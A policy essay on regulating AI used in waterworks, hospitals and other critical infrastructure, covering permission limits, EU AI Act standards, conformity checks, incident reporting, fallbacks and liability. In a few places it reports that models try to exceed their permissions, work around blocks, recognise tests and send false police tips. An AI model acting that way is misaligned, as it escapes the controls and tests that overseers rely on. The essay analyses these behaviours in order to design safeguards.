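A function-based rule could cover a general-purpose model through the permissions it has in each deployment. These permissions limit which files the model can read, which websites it can reach and which equipment it can operate. A regulator could require a list of permissions for each deployment and write the standard for the actions that list allows.

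Suppose an assistant at a waterworks can read maintenance reports and draft replies, and the network blocks all its other connections. The assistant cannot dose chlorine or contact the police, whatever the model outputs. The block works like an interlock, and a tester can check it by attempting the forbidden connections. Anthropic used a similar remedy when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The restriction must be outside the model, because the model may work around an instruction.

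This reply is less convincing when the job requires broad access. An agent that fills in forms on public websites can enter false information, and a network block cannot stop false police tips without also stopping true ones. The operator could require a person to approve each form, but that would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

Separate deployments can also hide a shared fault. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same model and each has a serious incident once every 20 years. Together they have 500 incidents a year, but nearly every firm sees its own incident as a freak accident. Someone has to collect the reports to find the pattern, and usually only the developer can retrain the model.

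The other reply is to regulate the model or its developer as well. The EU already does this to some extent through the AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose models based on their capabilities (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025)). The code of practice for these models requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking large-scale risks, and to give the people responsible enough resources (European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026)). These are process rules, and they don't limit what the model may do.

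The July amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for sectors such as finance. One authority can therefore examine both the model and the product. But if a waterworks uses another company's model to build its own controller, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the controller. If a fault involved both, the two authorities would need to share what they know.

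Plants need their own limits even if the developer is regulated, because the company that trained the model does not know the size of the tank or the temperature of the river and so cannot work out a maximum dose. In the op-ed's sectors, limits on each deployment should come first, because a cap on the dose or a blocked connection works whatever is wrong with the model. The developer's duties matter more as the model's permissions get broader.

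The two sets of rules could also supply different parts of one calculation. Suppose the developer's tests show that a model tries to exceed its permissions once in 10,000 tasks. A waterworks that gives it 200 tasks a day should expect an attempt every 50 days, or 365 attempts in 50 years. If the regulator will tolerate one successful attempt in those 50 years, the block may fail at most once in 365 attempts, a failure rate within safety integrity level 2. The waterworks can test the block, while the developer can measure the model's behaviour once for all its customers. But a model that is blocked may look for a way around the restriction, as Claude often did. The tester should therefore let the model keep trying after each refusal, and count the block as having failed if any try succeeds.

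## Who checks compliance, and what happens after a failure?

A regulator relying on a calculation like that one has to trust two test results, one from the model's developer and one from the waterworks. Under EU product law, legislators write broad requirements, standards bodies write the technical details, and the manufacturer often checks compliance itself. A government laboratory would not normally produce either test result.

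### How a law borrows its technical detail

EU product laws mostly contain *essential requirements*, which set a result to achieve or a hazard to address but leave the technical solution open. The European Commission then asks European standards bodies to write *harmonised standards* that supply the detail. It lists the finished standards it accepts in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

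A product that follows a listed standard gets a *presumption of conformity*. According to the European Commission, authorities must then treat the product as meeting the law unless they can show that it doesn't. A company may ignore the standard and meet the law in its own way, but then it has to prove that its product complies. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, so a provider that follows a standard on quality management still has to show by other means that its system is accurate.

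Stuart Russell wanted developers to prove safety before release. The presumption of conformity moves part of that burden onto the inspector, which is fair only if the standard is demanding. A joint committee of CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, though a large company can spare an engineer for years of meetings more easily than a patients' charity can. Commission officials attend but do not draft. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

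The work has also run late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament. They approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026 and adopted it on 12 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology rules, the standard became applicable on 14 October, after a Commission decision listed it in the Official Journal. The other AI Act standards were still in development that month, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

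### What the first two standards govern

EN 18286 describes a *quality management system*, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything" and is not specific to any sector. The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is more measured, although the final text may differ in places. It defines quality as compliance with the AI Act and notes that ISO 9001, the ordinary quality management standard, also includes customer expectations.

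Applied to the supplier of the chlorine controller, the draft works like this:

| Subject | What the supplier must do | What the supplier decides |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Write unambiguous ones that someone can verify | The highest dose |
| Testing | Set numerical limits or other measures for a pass | The limits and the number of runs |
| Outside suppliers | Set criteria for choosing them, and monitor them | How much the model's developer must disclose |
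| Monitoring in use | Define what counts as a breach | Whether one bad dose is enough, or five in a month |

Suppose one supplier caps the dose at 4 grams of chlorine per cubic metre and another at 40. Both could document the limit, test against it, keep the records and satisfy everything in the table. An inspector could still object to the second cap, because the draft requires suppliers to translate the law's requirements into features of the system, but the inspector would need to know about drinking water to do so.

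CEN-CENELEC's risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, went out for comment as a draft in May. It sets out steps for the provider to identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, reduce the risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider needs objective criteria for that judgement and has to consider the state of the art, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the provider proposes the tolerable rate itself.

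The draft also counts damage to critical infrastructure only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A long blackout qualifies, but a market crash that only makes people poorer probably doesn't.

There is a good reason to leave the numbers out, since no committee could write one set of limits for both hiring software and waterworks. The risk management draft states that other standards or regulations can require specific methods. Pressure cookers are regulated this way, with general duties in the EU directive on pressure equipment and the 4 kPa limit for opening the lid in the cooker standard. But the AI Act has no equivalent of the cooker standard. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, such as data quality, logging and cybersecurity, none of which is a sector. The standards on accuracy and robustness will come closest to governing what a system does,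 but it is hard to guess how many numbers they will contain.

Process rules can still prevent accidents. Knight Capital's losses, for example, began when a technician missed one server in an update. The EN 18286 draft requires a provider to be able to identify each version of its system and trace which companies received it, and to review the effects of changes, including unintended ones. Under the draft, providers should also consider, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems. Such interaction is the hazard in the example of the 100 funds, and a provider that sees only its own system will struggle to assess it well.

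### Who does the checking?

*Conformity assessment* is the check that a product meets its requirements. For most of the AI Act's listed uses, including critical infrastructure, the provider does this check alone. The provider compares its quality management system with the law, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. A chlorine controller could therefore qualify as high-risk and still reach the market without outside testing.

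A *notified body*, an outside organisation authorised by a government, must assess products such as lifts and many medical devices. A sector inspector may also visit after installation, as food and water inspectors already do.

| Who checks | What they can see | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Everything, including the tests that went badly | The provider | It profits from a pass |
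| A notified body | Documents, test results and sometimes the model itself | The provider, through fees | It earns its living from the companies it judges |
| A sector inspector | The installed system, the plant and its records | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | Visits are rare, and few inspectors know much about AI |

An outside check can miss fraud for years, as it did at the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's quality system, but it announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed too many ruptures. By then, more than 300,000 women had received PIP implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had been under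 no general duty to make surprise visits or to test the implants themselves.

An AI provider could submit one version of a model and install another more easily than a manufacturer could hide barrels of silicone. An inspector at the plant can catch this by calculating a short digital fingerprint of the installed file and comparing it with that of the approved version. The same inspector can take a water sample, which requires no knowledge of AI. An advantage of rules based on function is that the people who already check the water can check the new controller's results.

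But someone has to employ those people. When the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, one reason it gave was that national authorities and assessment arrangements were being set up slowly. The Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, when a large company breaks its duties for high-risk systems, but these fines deter a company only if it thinks someone might check.

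### How have outcome rules fared elsewhere?

Under the Building Act 1991, New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a national code that set the results buildings had to achieve. For example, roofs and outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damp or damage. Builders could follow an official worked solution or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would work as well.

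Many builders then put up houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding, no drainage gap behind it, and small eaves or none. Rain got in at the joints and could not get out, and the timber frames rotted. In 2009, the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

The required result was sensible, but it described how a wall would perform over many years. The person approving the wall had to decide in days, and nobody had a practical test for long-term performance. Councils and certifiers relied on drawings and manufacturers' claims, and the private certifiers competed for builders' business. The political scientist Peter May, in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), blamed a system that gave builders freedom without holding anyone accountable for the results. A change to the timber rules in the 1990s also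 contributed, because it let builders use untreated frames, which rot faster. Later official solutions returned to more detailed requirements, including a drained gap behind the riskier walls.

Volkswagen was able to cheat on US emissions tests because the test procedure was precise and predictable. Regulators measured nitrogen oxides while a car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, then turned the emission controls up. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

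Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. One of the two Volkswagens they tested emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The university published the results in 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering other explanations before it confessed. The EU has since added a road test. An AI model may also learn to recognise tests, so a regulator can copy the method by comparing test results with logs from ordinary use.

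In *The Law of the Test* (2017), the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash point out that Volkswagen's emissions cheating was not an isolated case. Makers of heavy diesel engines had settled similar accusations with the US government in 1998. Companies design for the test, so an outcome rule can be no better than its test and the monitoring that follows. Coglianese, who also co-wrote the study that distinguished design, outcome and process rules, argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that outcome rules owe their good reputation more to theory than to evidence.

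His earlier work with David Lazer gives a rough guide to when each type of rule is suitable. An outcome rule makes sense if a regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost, especially when firms differ and need different methods. A design rule is better if nobody can measure the result but the firms are much alike. Process rules are for cases where the result is hard to measure and firms vary too much for one design. By this guide, an outcome rule suits chlorine in drinking water but not a market crash, because no one can measure a single trading program's share of the crash.

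Child-resistant packaging is a success that meets these conditions. A 1970 American law allowed regulators to require it for dangerous household products and medicines. They set a performance test rather than prescribing a cap design. Testers give packages to groups of children aged about three and a half to four, up to 200 in all. The children have five minutes to open them, then the tester shows them how, and they have five more. At least 85% must fail before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still have failed by the end. To stop manufacturers from sealing the bottle shut, 90% of a panel of older adults must be able to open it.

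Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had prevented about 460 deaths of young children from prescription drugs between 1974 and 1992, reducing the death rate by up to 45%. The test works partly because a bottle cap works the same way in a test as in a kitchen, and the children in the test are as eager to open it as any others. But the original adult testers were too young, and older people who struggled with the caps sometimes left them off. Regulators switched to older testers in 1995.

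### How fast can anyone put things right?

Wallis asks for "instant remediation". Suppose 200 hospitals use the same AI system to set drug doses, each for 50 patients a day, and an update makes it harm one patient in 1,000, or ten a day. If staff take 14 days to notice the pattern and two more to restore the old version, the fault harms 160 patients. Restoring it instantly would reduce this to 140, but noticing the fault a week sooner would reduce it to 90.

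Releasing the update to ten hospitals first would help more, because the fault would then harm about eight people in the same 16 days. It would probably take longer to notice, though, since seven cases in a fortnight stand out less than 140.

*Incident reporting* is meant to get failures noticed sooner. Under *Article 73* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The EN 18286 draft lists deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Providers can send an incomplete report first. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police took two months to detect and report, far longer than any of these deadlines allows, although a tip marked as spam would hardly count as a serious incident.

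According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), one aim of the reporting duty is to detect risks early. The definition of a serious incident fits that aim poorly. For infrastructure, an incident must cause a "serious and irreversible disruption". Spain restored power after 16 hours, so on a literal reading even a national blackout might not qualify unless it also killed or seriously hurt someone. Near misses don't qualify, although reports of them could warn other plants before anyone is harmed.

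British law has a similar gap, according to PauseAI UK (2026), which submitted evidence to Parliament on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in January. The bill's reporting criteria mostly concerned an incident's size, such as how many users it affected and for how long. A new kind of failure in a small plant could therefore be treated as an ordinary fault, and the same model could fail the same way in a large plant. PauseAI UK proposed making new kinds of machine-learning failure reportable even when someone had prevented the harm, and sending the details to the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

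In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose models, about safety incidents.

Once someone notices the fault, there are three usual remedies. In a *recall*, the maker takes back or repairs every unit it has sold. This works for pressure cookers, and for software the maker can update remotely, but not for a model that anyone can download.

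A *rollback* restores an earlier version. The operator must have kept that version and its settings, and must know which change caused the problem. Knight's staff guessed wrong and made the losses worse. Even a correct rollback doesn't undo the commands the faulty version already sent. If the faulty controller closed a valve, the restored version may not detect that the valve should be open.

A *shutdown* stops the system, which helps only if the plant has a safe state or another way to keep running. PauseAI UK considered the most important weakness in the British bill to be that it did not require operators to be able to switch off a machine-learning system, or to have a fallback once they had done so. Ministers could order a shutdown on national security grounds, but the operator might have no means of obeying. An operator without a fallback also has a reason to leave a misbehaving system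 on, since the alternative is an immediate blackout.

PauseAI UK's amendment would require operators to identify their essential functions, keep the ability to run them at a basic level without the AI, and keep the ability to disable or isolate it. They would have to test both abilities regularly and report the results. The group is not neutral, since it campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, but its argument for the amendment does not depend on its wider views. Its main example is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which did not involve AI. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks had trouble working without them.

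A fallback is expensive, and operators forget how to use it. A waterworks could keep its operators in practice by running without its AI controller for a day every few months, on a date the inspector picks. These runs would also produce the test results the amendment requires.

Remedies work best when somebody keeps a record of what happened and can reverse it. Exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash because they knew the buyer, seller and price of each one. Nobody can reverse a death or the leak of a patient's medical record. For harms like these, a safeguard is useful only if it acts beforehand, because afterwards the only remedy is compensation.

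### Who pays for the harm?

When a hospital runs one company's software on another company's model and a patient dies, the hospital, the software company and the model's developer can each blame the others. The developer can say it never intended the model for medicine. The software company can say that it could not see inside the model and that the hospital ignored its instructions. The hospital can say it bought an approved product. The patient's family does not have the model or the logs to check these claims. The claims may all be true, because the death may have depended on all three decisions.

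A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how blame can end up with the person closest to the accident. A Volvo driven by Uber's software hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

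US crash investigators criticised the driver, Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver, Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. "Proper oversight of all operations" can easily turn into an arrangement like this, where a person is there mainly to take the blame.

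Injured people have a better chance under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that anyone was careless. If the model was a defective component, they could claim the full amount from either the software company or the model's developer, and those two would settle how to share it. The developer would still be liable if the defect came from a later update that it controlled.

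Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose what it knows, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the death, was likely.

The directive does not cover several of Wallis's harms. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but it excludes companies and purely financial losses. Investors who lost money in a crash and shops that lost sales in a blackout would need another law. The hospital counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the product, so a claim against it would otherwise depend on national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in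 2022 to make such claims easier where AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

A right to compensation is also worth little against a company that no longer exists. Many of New Zealand's leaky homes came from developers who set up a company for one project and closed it afterwards. The courts held councils liable for careless inspections, and any party at fault could have to pay the whole sum if the others had gone. Ratepayers therefore paid for much of the damage builders had caused, and many owners covered much of the rest. A small AI supplier could disappear just as easily, so a regulator might reasonably require it to carry insurance before its controller is used in a town's water supply.
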